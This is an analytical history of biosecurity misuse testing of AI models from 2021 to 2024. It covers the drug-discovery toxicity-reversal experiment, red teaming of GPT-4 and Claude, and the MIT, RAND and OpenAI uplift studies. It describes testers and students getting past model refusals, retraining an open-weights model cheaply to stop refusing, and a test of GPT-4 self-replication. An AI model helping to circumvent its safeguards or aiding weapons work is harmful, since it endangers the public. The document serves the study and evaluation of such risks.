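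The organizers of the 2021 conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, wrote in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that he and his colleagues had never thought about this, although they had spent decades using computers to improve health. While preparing the talk, he and his colleague Fabio Urbina decided to find out what their own software would do.

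The company had a model that proposed new molecules and other models that predicted how each one would behave in the body. The system normally penalized molecules that looked toxic, but the team reversed the penalty so that it searched for them. In under six hours, on the company's own server, it generated 40,000 candidates that met the team's threshold, including several known chemical weapons. Many of the others were new, and the software predicted that some would be more toxic than the known weapons, though nobody synthesized any of the candidates.

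Urbina and Ekins reported the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022 with two co-authors from arms control, Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory and Filippa Lentzos of King's College London. Lentzos is also attached to SIPRI and, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Task force*, coordinates the nongovernmental organizations that follow the Biological Weapons Convention. The team withheld details of the method, and Ekins says Spiez reviewed and approved the article before submission. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more details.

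This was a full misuse test, in which the team gave an AI model the goal an attacker would have and recorded what it produced. It most resembles red teaming by a model's owner. Because the experiment involved chemistry, it falls just outside biological misuse testing as defined here, but the same approach could have been used with a model trained on biological data.

The software that generated the 40,000 molecules also predicted their toxicity, and nobody measured whether any of the new ones were toxic. The known weapons among them are better evidence, because they were not in the training data and scientists already knew they were lethal. At least some of the predictions were therefore right, but this doesn't show how many of the others were wrong.

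The team also didn't check whether anyone could make the new molecules. In Project Bacchus, by contrast, people new to weapons did the physical work and nobody designed anything. Ekins and Urbina were experts using software they had built themselves, so their experiment couldn't show whether a beginner would have made any progress. It also had no control group working without the model. Chemists can already find lethal compounds in the published literature, so the marginal risk from a list of new ones depends on what advantages they would give an attacker over the known ones.

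The result is also hard to extend to pathogens. A toxic molecule has to reach its target in the body and interfere with it. A virus has to do that and also copy itself, survive the immune system and pass to another person. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says that, with current models, designing transmissible biological agents is more complicated than designing toxic molecules. The Spiez experiment is therefore much better evidence about whether institutions were willing to test AI than about how dangerous AI was in biology.

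### Who was responsible for the experiment

Spiez raised the concern and asked the company to think about it, and the company supplied the chemists and the model. The test was partly an accident, because Spiez had asked for a talk and the company might just as easily have presented general reflections without testing anything.

The company's control of the model mattered a great deal. Unlike Russia with its modified anthrax strain, the company wanted to take part. It was also small, and could run the software that same week without asking anyone. A large AI company with an unreleased model, competitors and worried lawyers would probably have been harder to persuade.

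On the three checks, the experiment itself looks independent of AI safety. The people involved came from drug discovery, a defense laboratory and academic arms control. The Swiss government set up the conference, and the company had developed its software with grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up published that July, also lists an NIH grant. The conference started from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

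AI governance ideas did appear in the article's proposed remedies. The article suggested that companies could control access to their models, and gave as an example OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which at first had a waiting list. It also cited a 2021 paper by Carina Prunkl and colleagues on the social impact statements that AI conferences were asking researchers to write. Several of that paper's authors had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Prunkl was one of the article's two named reviewers. The experiment was over by the time the article was written and reviewed, so none of this could have prompted it.

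*Bio Plus X* and the Spiez experiment are independent of AI safety, but they aren't fully independent of each other, which is another reason not to count the evidence twice. Lentzos co-wrote one of the briefing papers for *Bio Plus X* in 2018, Invernizzi worked at the laboratory that held the conferences, and both belonged to a fairly small circle of European specialists in biological arms control.

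### Criticism and official interest

The four authors wrote that they had been naive about misuse and that their field didn't train people to think about it. Evans objected to this explanation in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (2022). It implies that the remedy is more training and better intentions, and he thought both inadequate. In his view, whether anyone asks if an AI tool could do harm depends on institutional culture, economics, politics and ethics as much as on the science. He also doubted that physical security would help much with emerging biotechnology, because it is unclear what the threats are and what needs protecting.

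The history of the experiment supports him. Ekins's company had worked on toxicity for years, including projects on Ebola and neurotoxins, without asking whether its work could be misused. Its staff were no better trained in 2021 than in 2020, but they began asking because the company received an invitation from an institution whose job was to raise that question.

Looking back in his slides, Ekins credits publication with drawing more people into the discussion of dual use, but wonders, "should it have even happened?" He recommends that researchers weigh benefits against risks before they begin, and ask whether they should do such work at all. Information hazards are a stronger concern for a design tool than for a chatbot, because a successful test of a design tool produces a list of possible weapons, and a tester who deletes the list still knows how to produce another. A chatbot test can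 end in a score, which is fairly safe to publish.

That may be why the experiment did not make testing a regular practice. The article recommended ethics training, a code of conduct, restricted access to models and a hotline for reporting suspicious work. A later list of ten recommendations, which Ekins reproduces, adds human oversight and regulation of software. Neither list recommends that other companies test their own models for misuse, although the article noted that hundreds of companies were using similar AI and asked how many had considered that it could be misused.

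Governments quickly took an interest. According to Ekins, the White House's science office and the National Security Council were in touch with him in March 2022, the month of publication. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. He was also invited that month to a workshop in The Hague, organized with the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. In August the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which had run Project Bacchus, invited him to present the work, and he gave a talk to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US Energy Department laboratory. The FBI also phoned him.

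Within six months, and before ChatGPT existed, a result about AI and chemical weapons had reached most of the American institutions that might have started their own tests. Ekins describes talks, invitations and conversations about working together. Some of those institutions may have gone on to test models in secret, as the Pentagon had done with its germ plant, but no public record from 2022 shows that they did. They also had little reason to think of language models yet. The experiment was about software that designs molecules, so an official who built on it would have begun with chemical and biological design tools.

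### AI safety writing on biology before August 2022

AI safety writers had mentioned biology for years, usually in scenarios where the AI itself caused the harm. In a 2008 essay on AI as a global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a superhuman AI that mastered the chemistry of proteins and used it to build its own machinery. A test for this danger would check whether an AI's goals conflicted with its makers', not whether a person could use an obedient chatbot to plan an attack.

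*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, was about people using AI to carry out attacks. Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the group of 26 authors, which included people from OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for a New American Security. They sorted threats into digital ones such as automated phishing, physical ones such as drone attacks, and political ones such as fake videos. Biological weapons were not among the main scenarios. The group discussed biotechnology chiefly as an older field whose experience with dual-use research could be useful to AI researchers.

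The same report recommended red teaming for AI systems, an idea it took from computer security and the military. By early 2018, AI safety researchers were therefore publicly asking for adversarial tests of AI, without singling out biology. A year later, arms-control researchers at SIPRI wrote about AI and biological weapons without asking for tests. Someone who had read both could have thought of testing AI models for biological misuse. The AI safety researchers were better placed to act on that idea than those at SIPRI. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2018 report, then worked at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

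Even researchers who studied both dangers tended to treat them as separate problems. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, separately estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI not aligned with human values. The institute's work on both dangers had produced O'Brien and Nelson's paper, but not yet a published test.

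In the spring of 2022, arms-control work influenced AI safety more than the reverse. Ekins spoke with an AI risk group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April, after the article appeared. In June the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika published an analysis of how AI research might lead to catastrophe. They included weaponization among the dangers and cited the Spiez experiment, which a Swiss defense laboratory had prompted, as an example.

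Terrorism researchers, meanwhile, had already tested a language model. In 2020, while OpenAI still restricted access to GPT-3, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, a California graduate school known for its work on nonproliferation, examined whether the model could produce extremist propaganda. They found that it could do so convincingly with little effort from the user. Their study makes it easier to believe that security specialists would eventually have tested a language model for help with biological weapons too, and it shows that they could do so before general release if the company gave them access. In 2020, though, propaganda was the obvious worry about software that wrote fluently and often got its facts wrong. No published test of a language model for biological misuse is known from before August 2022.

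## August 2022 to July 2023: AI companies commission the first tests of language models

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to probe it that month. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later and GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Before GPT-4's release, the experts ran the first known tests of whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. A second project began in February 2023, when the consultancy Gryphon Scientific started questioning Claude, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

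### How OpenAI chose the risks and the testers

OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts, mainly from 13 fields that included biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risks, cybersecurity, fairness, economics, law and education. OpenAI said it chose these fields partly because earlier AI systems had already shown some of the risks and because people were increasingly interested in using language models in some of the fields.

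Neither reason explains the attention to biological weapons very well. There was no publicly known case of a language model helping with one, and growing interest among ordinary users is weak evidence of interest among terrorists. The Spiez experiment, published five months before the recruiting began, may have prompted people to consider the subject, although it used software that designs molecules.

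OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) comes closer to an explanation. It groups biological risk with cybersecurity, international security and long-term alignment, which is the problem of making sure an advanced AI does what its makers intend. It says the experts also helped OpenAI assess dangers that will matter for very advanced AI, such as power-seeking. As part of the same program, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI therefore tested for biological misuse as part of a wider search for severe dangers, and some of that search came directly from the field of AI safety.

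OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favored the risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". This suggests that academics and AI companies set the agenda, rather than biodefense agencies and arms-control bodies. But OpenAI was warning about bias across the whole exercise, from hate speech to economics, so the remark can't show where the idea of testing biology came from. Some of the academics may also have worked on biosecurity.

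The technical report's staff credits list only Sarah Shoker for red teaming on nonproliferation and national security. Shoker is a political scientist whose 2021 book was about drone warfare, so her background is closer to security studies than to AI safety. Lama Ahmad led the expert red teaming as a whole. AI safety researchers were also involved. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, worked with Shoker on forecasting whether GPT-4's release would speed up competition among AI developers. Miles Brundage, who had led the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was an in-house tester and contributed to the system card, which takes its definition of red teaming from a 2020 paper he also led.

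OpenAI thanked 41 outside testers by name, without giving their employers or subjects. Two of them, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, were the AI safety researchers who had cited the Spiez experiment that June. Murgia (2023) lists 14 testers and their affiliations in *OpenAI's red team*, a *Financial Times* article. The 14 include a chemist, a lawyer in Nairobi, a writing teacher and two fellows at policy institutes who worked on military AI and on defense and intelligence technology, but nobody from a biosecurity organization. At least one person with expertise in biological risk must have taken part, since OpenAI says it recruited from that field, but that person has not been publicly identified.

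Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on GPT-4, and most of those Murgia interviewed earned about $100 an hour. At that rate, OpenAI paid each expert at most about $4,000. Any of the biosecurity nonprofits could have paid that much, but in the autumn of 2022 none of them could have bought permission to use the model.

### What the testers found

OpenAI's testers treated nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons as one category. They used an early version of GPT-4 with few safeguards to see whether it could supply information that a weapon maker would need. They also asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions. Research was faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate.

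OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone make such a weapon, because that also requires materials and equipment that are often hard to get. It saw the main danger in the model's ability to find obscure public information and explain it to non-experts. GPT-4 could also give useful feedback on a user's plans. But its answers, especially long ones, were often vague, impractical or wrong, and the testers could not get it to devise new biochemical substances.

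The comparison with search engines lacked the controls of an uplift study. The testers chose the questions themselves, knew which tool they were using, and weren't randomly assigned to groups. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, Gaulkin (2023) noted that there had been no rigorous comparison of speed. OpenAI thought GPT-4 would most help people without scientific training, but experts' search times can't establish that. A novice might save more time than an expert because she has more to look up, or less because she can't tell which answers are wrong. OpenAI also reported most of its findings for all four kinds of weapon together, so it is hard to tell how far they apply to biology.

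Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and one of the testers, told Murgia that he had connected GPT-4 to other software, including a source of scientific papers, and used it to suggest an entirely new compound that could serve as a chemical weapon. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that testers could not obtain new substances, but the statement probably refers to the model alone. Like the Spiez experiment, White's test produced only a suggested compound.

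Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations was much calmer. She spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly the version without safeguards, and told Gaulkin, "I didn't think it was that scary". She regarded the model as one more tool for people who already meant harm. But she told Murgia that she had not expected such a detailed guide when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. Her tests covered disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, so her reaction is weak evidence about biological risks.

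The security testers agreed that GPT-4's answers became considerably safer during their testing. OpenAI used their findings to train the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, notably those about chemicals. It had time to do this because it released the model about seven months after initial training ended.

Outside specialists in biological weapons commented on the exercise. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a biosecurity nonprofit, told Gaulkin he was glad OpenAI had pointed out that information is only one ingredient of a weapon. From what he had read, the model did not seem to supply the scientific steps that come after someone has obtained the materials. Ian Stewart, a senior figure at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, said in March 2023 that he hoped more people in his field would engage with language models. His center is part of the Middlebury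 Institute, where researchers had already tested GPT-3 for extremist propaganda in 2020.

### Gryphon questions Claude

*Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) gives the fullest account of the second project. Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, prepared it for a Senate forum on AI risk in December 2023. The staff he assigned to the project had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Gryphon had been working with developers of language models since February 2023.

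Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), on July 26, 2023, five days after it and other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The company reported that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours over six months testing its model. It didn't name the experts, but Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identifies Gryphon as the firm Anthropic hired for those hours. The hours were all spent on biology, and they total more than three times what any one of OpenAI's testers put in.

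The work began with a threat model, a description of which information would be dangerous and how accurate and frequent it would have to be. Anthropic gave the experts a private version of Claude without the monitoring and enforcement tools it used on the public product. The experts learned to get past the model's refusals and wrote several dozen questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage of making and using a biological weapon.

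The testers asked each question at least ten times, because a language model's output is partly random and it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Casagrande reports that the models answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always. Anthropic wrote, more mildly, that in most of the areas studied the model did not often produce expert-level knowledge.

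The two statements are compatible. If a model gets a question right one time in five, the chance that it gets the question wrong ten times in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, so ten tries will produce at least one correct answer about 89 percent of the time. A tester would record that the model can answer the question, although most of its answers are wrong. An attacker who couldn't tell the right answer from the wrong ones would gain little from such a model. Anthropic also noted that doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. Someone who needed ten correct answers from a model that got each one right 80 percent of the time would have only about an 11 percent chance of getting them all.

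Ten tries are also too few to measure small differences between models. A model that is right half the time will score three or lower, or seven or higher, in about a third of such tests. Gryphon and the developers therefore ran a larger test, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. With 10,000 answers to each question, the measured share of correct answers will usually be within one percentage point of the true figure. If 10,000 was the total for all the questions, the error would still be only a few points. Software presumably did most of the marking, because if each question had 10,000 answers, the experts' 150 hours would have allowed only about four seconds per answer. Anthropic says that it used the project to build automated tests from the experts' knowledge.

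The larger test was meant to measure progress. The developers supplied versions of their models that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Anthropic also found signs that its larger models were more capable. It judged that a model without safeguards could give an attacker a small but quickly growing advantage over the internet alone, and it expected serious risk within two or three years. Neither Gryphon nor Anthropic published the questions or the scores, so outsiders have had to trust both the results and the forecast.

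In response to the tests, Anthropic adjusted Claude's training, which reduced harmful answers, and added filters to the public version. It also hired Gryphon again to decide which kinds of misuse mattered most. Gryphon held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts, who broadened what Anthropic was looking for beyond weapons that kill large numbers of people to include, among other things, attacks on ecosystems and on laboratories.

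Casagrande acknowledged that the questioning could not show whether the models' knowledge was enough for an attack, or whether a search engine or a library would have been as useful. RAND and OpenAI soon tried to answer the second question with comparison groups.

### Who approached whom

The most direct evidence on who started the Claude project is Casagrande's statement that Anthropic "originally approached us to red-team the models". It is credible because he was writing to senators about events in which he had taken part, and his consultancy would have looked more impressive if it had raised the alarm itself. The dates also fit, since six months before Anthropic's announcement is the end of January.

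Casagrande's surprise also supports him. He told the senators that he had been "surprised and dismayed" by the extent of the models' knowledge, and told Semafor that they were far more capable in science than he had expected. Someone who had been pressing AI companies to test their models would probably have expected more. But Casagrande had already worked with people who worried about AI, having written a survey of bioengineering in 2020 with researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

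Anthropic's approach to Gryphon shows that an AI company acted first, but not that the biosecurity community would otherwise have done nothing. It is weaker evidence of what Gryphon would have done without Anthropic, because consultancies usually start a project when a client approaches and pays them. Only three months had passed since ChatGPT's release, which is little time for a firm to notice a new technology, find money and design a study.

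Anthropic's stated motives suggest that its biological testing grew out of concern about AI safety. In its July announcement, Anthropic credited "AI researchers" with noticing that models might gain abilities relevant to national security, and said that researchers had called for measuring those risks. It described biology as a test project for a method it hoped to extend to other dangers, including deception by AI systems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, trained as a biologist before turning to AI and co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Either background could have led him to consider the biological danger, but his stated purpose before 2023 was to make advanced AI safe.

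The announcement also called for new, impartial organizations to run national-security tests of AI models. The company would have had less reason to ask for them if biodefense institutions had been offering to run the tests.

### Would an earlier test have found anything?

Casagrande told the senators that the timing of his study was unique. He thought that if Gryphon had done it a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low, because the models did not understand scientific concepts then. He also thought that models that could really help an attacker might already have been on the market if Gryphon had done the study a year later.

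The first half of this claim is better supported, because it rests on the large test, in which the simulated older models did worse. But a simulated model is not the real one, and a firm that sells testing benefits from the idea that now is the right time to test. The second half is an extrapolation and was probably somewhat premature. Anthropic did not say until 2025, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?*, that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

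Casagrande's view weakens the criticism that the biosecurity community should have tested language models in 2021 or early 2022. A biodefense laboratory that did so would probably have found that the models wrote fluently but got the science wrong. It might then have reported that they posed little risk and returned to its usual work. Its staff would have had to expect rapid improvement to test the models again a year later. AI safety researchers were preoccupied with forecasting AI progress, and this may have been as important a contribution as the concern about biology.

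His remark needs qualifying for the second half of 2022, because GPT-4 already existed by then and OpenAI's testers were finding that it could shorten research by hours. An outside laboratory would have had only the weaker models on public sale. Two equally skilled teams could therefore have reached opposite conclusions in the same month if OpenAI had given only one of them access to GPT-4.

### The box at the White House

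The accounts of the GPT-4 and Claude projects mention no earlier test of a language model by a biosecurity organization or a biodefense agency. This is weak evidence that there were none, because an AI company has little reason to describe other people's tests and a classified test would not appear. A comment by John Burden, who studies how to evaluate AI systems at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, slightly strengthens that evidence. He told Gaulkin that he had read policy papers on such dangers, but did not think he had seen anyone report what they had tried on an actual system and what it could do. Researchers in various fields posted informal attempts to extract dangerous information from ChatGPT after its release in November 2022, but OpenAI had already been recruiting testers for three months by then.

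The closest thing to a test that a biosecurity scientist began on his own initiative is a demonstration by Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had warned for years about the misuse of synthetic biology. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that in 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a dangerous pathogen, and that its instructions were accurate. He put the separate components into test tubes without assembling them, and a colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. The colleague was almost certainly Casagrande, because Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes him entering the White House grounds with such a box.

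The briefing's date helps establish who came first, but the evidence for it is thin. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, places the briefing in the spring of 2023. At the end of April 2026, the New York Times wrote that it took place "nearly three years ago", which fits late spring or summer 2023. On either account, it came after Gryphon had started work for Anthropic and well after OpenAI had begun testing GPT-4.

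Like Project Bacchus and *The Guardian*'s order of smallpox DNA, Esvelt's demonstration was meant to show that something could be done. Esvelt is an expert who could recognize a good answer, and he did not measure how often ChatGPT would have answered correctly or how much it added to a biologist's own knowledge.

It is still the best evidence from this period that biosecurity specialists would have tested chatbots even if no AI company had asked them to. Esvelt needed no company's permission, and he acted within months of ChatGPT's release, sooner than the record of biodefense agencies would suggest. But either he or the man who carried the box could have picked up the idea from an AI company. The man was already working for Anthropic, and Esvelt has consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI, although The New York Times gives no dates.

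### Who contributed what

The table assigns the four contributions for the two company projects and for the demonstration.

| Contribution | GPT-4, from August 2022 | Claude, from February 2023 | White House demonstration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the concern | OpenAI staff, possibly prompted by academics; the individual is unknown | Anthropic, which credited AI researchers | Esvelt, a biosecurity scientist |
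| Asking for a test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nobody had to ask |
| Supplying the expertise | Outside experts, with the biologists unidentified | Gryphon's virologists and microbiologists | Esvelt |
| Giving access to the model | OpenAI, before release | Anthropic, without some of the public safeguards | Anyone could use ChatGPT |

The Claude column is easier to interpret. People whose declared purpose was AI safety asked for the test and controlled the model, and Anthropic had to hire biodefense specialists for their knowledge. It is less certain whether Gryphon tested Claude before its release. The work started a few weeks before Anthropic first offered Claude to customers in March 2023, but most of the 150 hours must have come later. Anthropic could still use the findings to improve the filters and the next version, which it released that July.

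It is unclear who at OpenAI put biological risk on the list of 13 fields for GPT-4. The company employed AI safety researchers, security specialists and many engineers who were neither, and the person can't be identified from its reasons for choosing the fields. If it was Brundage or a colleague with a similar background, AI safety researchers began both projects. If it was Shoker, someone from security studies began the first known test from inside an AI company, where she had access that her former colleagues in universities and think tanks lacked.

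## June 2023 to January 2024: The first comparisons with the internet, and the objections

The company projects left open whether a chatbot gives an attacker anything that a search engine would not. Between June 2023 and January 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), RAND and OpenAI published four studies relevant to this question. The two MIT studies had no comparison group working without a chatbot. The RAND and OpenAI studies did, and neither found a statistically significant advantage for the people who had a model.

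### A class at MIT

Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer behind the White House demonstration, also conceived the first known published test of chatbots for biological misuse that no AI company had commissioned. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, which took place in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. Students without a scientific background, together with some instructors, formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and several other publicly available models.

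The chatbots named four potential pandemic pathogens and answered most of the groups' questions about how someone might obtain them. Two groups met occasional refusals, and both found ways around them. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make such pathogens widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them. They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and said this was mainly because the public knows little about plausible pandemic pathogens.

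The class had no control group, and the students could use search engines on their own devices throughout, so nobody can tell how much of what they found came from the chatbots. Each group reported its own findings, and nobody scored the answers. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, which probably helped them ask good questions. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They called the work a qualitative classroom exercise and said they published it because the results worried them.

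For the history of testing, their recommendations matter more than their results. They wanted outside specialists in catastrophic biological risk to evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before the public could use it. This request was public and came from biosecurity scientists, but OpenAI had begun recruiting testers for GPT-4 ten months earlier. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA.

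### A model without its safeguards

Esvelt's group then compared two versions of the same model. In July 2023 Meta had released Llama 2 as an open-weights model, publishing its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights can run it on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, tested the largest version of Llama 2 and a copy that other developers had retrained in this way.

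The 17 participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They spent one to three hours asking both versions how to obtain a particular virus, and could also search the web. Gopal and colleagues chose a virus that they thought had about a 5 percent chance of spreading if someone released it today. They told participants to make their pretended malice obvious. They did this to simulate a future model with reliable safeguards, because even a model with imperfect safeguards would probably refuse a self-declared terrorist.

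Eleven of the 17 participants followed that instruction closely. The original version almost always refused them, while the altered one nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found the altered version much more helpful. No participant collected all the information they would have needed, although one came very close.

This comparison measures the effect of the safeguards, but it can't show what the model added to the internet, because no participant worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues also questioned the altered model whenever a participant had missed something, and found that it could supply every missing piece. But they had already drawn up a checklist of the right answers, so they knew what to ask and which replies to ignore. The participants lacked that knowledge and wasted considerable time on invented facts and citations.

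The exercise did show that outsiders no longer needed a company's cooperation to test a model without safeguards. In 2022 only OpenAI could have provided such a version of GPT-4. Gopal and colleagues put the cost of retraining Llama 2 to drop its refusals at $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model. From the summer of 2023, a biodefense laboratory could have run the same kind of test on its own, although on a weaker model than the best proprietary ones.

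### RAND's planning exercise

RAND ran the first published study that compared teams with and without a language model. Its interim report, released in October 2023, contained worrying answers from models, but RAND said it was not yet clear whether these went beyond what was already online. RAND published the full study in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

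Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. For each scenario, three teams of three people wrote a plan for a biological attack. One team had only the internet, while the other two each had the internet and one of two unidentified language models, LLM A and LLM B. The researchers randomly assigned the 12 teams to scenarios and tools. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the work. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone used to language models.

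Four experts in biology scored whether the biology in the plans would work, and four experts in security scored whether the operations would. The eight judges first scored separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and scored again. The scale ran from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one.

Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a measure of "viability" by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalizes lopsided plans, which better reflects how little a good operation is worth if the biology fails. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, for a geometric mean of about 2.4, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

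The table gives the average scores. The p-value in brackets is the probability of seeing a gap at least that wide between those teams and the internet-only teams if the model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Average score, from 1 to 9 | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.63 (p = 0.68) | 3.13 (p = 0.22) |
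| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.94 (p = 0.14) | 2.81 (p = 0.56) |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.64 (p = 0.87) | 2.96 (p = 0.25) |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30 for viability, 0.22 points less than the internet-only teams (p = 0.64). No plan reached the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7. Mouton and colleagues also read the conversation logs and found some answers they called "unfortunate", but judged that these mostly repeated what was already online. Teams using LLM A complained that it refused too often. LLM B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers.

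Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models available in the summer of 2023. The scores alone can't support such a firm conclusion. With only 12 teams, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one point, and its results are compatible with an average improvement of up to about 0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger, though a standard calculation from their figures suggests closer to 16 times. They acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

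RAND's publicity was less careful. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) quotes RAND as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. That claim is about attacks in general, but the exercise assessed only written plans and tested two models over one summer.

Differences between teams also seem to have mattered more than the models did. RAND added three teams, all with a model, to one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was skilled at getting around models' refusals and received the highest score, but its members told RAND that they had relied mainly on scientific papers. Only four judges scored its plan, and they did so without the discussion that lowered the other teams' scores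 by more than half a point on average. None of the three teams had a counterpart with the same background and no model, so their scores can't show how much a model helps a beginner.

Casagrande had described the findings differently in December 2023, when he told senators that teams with a model did better on operational planning. The published scores partly support him. Teams with LLM A beat the internet-only team on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, leading by an average of 0.88 points. But teams with LLM B did slightly worse than the internet-only teams, and neither difference was statistically significant.

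The two accounts are compatible because Casagrande was describing one part of the score, while RAND's headline finding combined both parts. It is less clear whether LLM A caused the lead. Mouton and colleagues found no conclusive evidence in the logs that the better operational plans came from knowledge contained in the model. They thought the team with scores of 1.25 and 4.50 may have worked more on operations and less on biology. If so, part of the apparent advantage came from how that team divided its time. They also noted that with two models and two kinds of score, chance alone could easily have put the model teams ahead in one of the four comparisons.

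### OpenAI's study of 100 people

Six days after RAND announced its results, OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4.

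Participants worked alone, under supervision, for up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. It based the tasks on different pathogens and processes so that no participant would learn how to make any one weapon. Gryphon's experts graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, on a ten-point scale, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. For completeness, meaning how much of the necessary detail an answer included, the differences were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear improvement in originality, speed or how difficult people found the tasks.

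None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. At the usual threshold of 0.05, a test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real effect. OpenAI had 50 possible comparisons, from five tasks, five measures and two groups of people. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 92 percent. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so with 50 comparisons a p-value would have to be below 0.001 to be significant.

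OpenAI qualified the negative result in a footnote, noting that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It didn't specify the group, but probably meant the experts, who showed the larger difference. A team that had named total accuracy in advance as its main measure could therefore have reported a positive result from the same data. OpenAI also argued that ordinary significance tests suit this subject badly because they guard against false alarms, while missing a real danger is the greater concern in safety testing. It described its finding as "at most a mild uplift", which is a fair summary for the experts, though the evidence is only suggestive.

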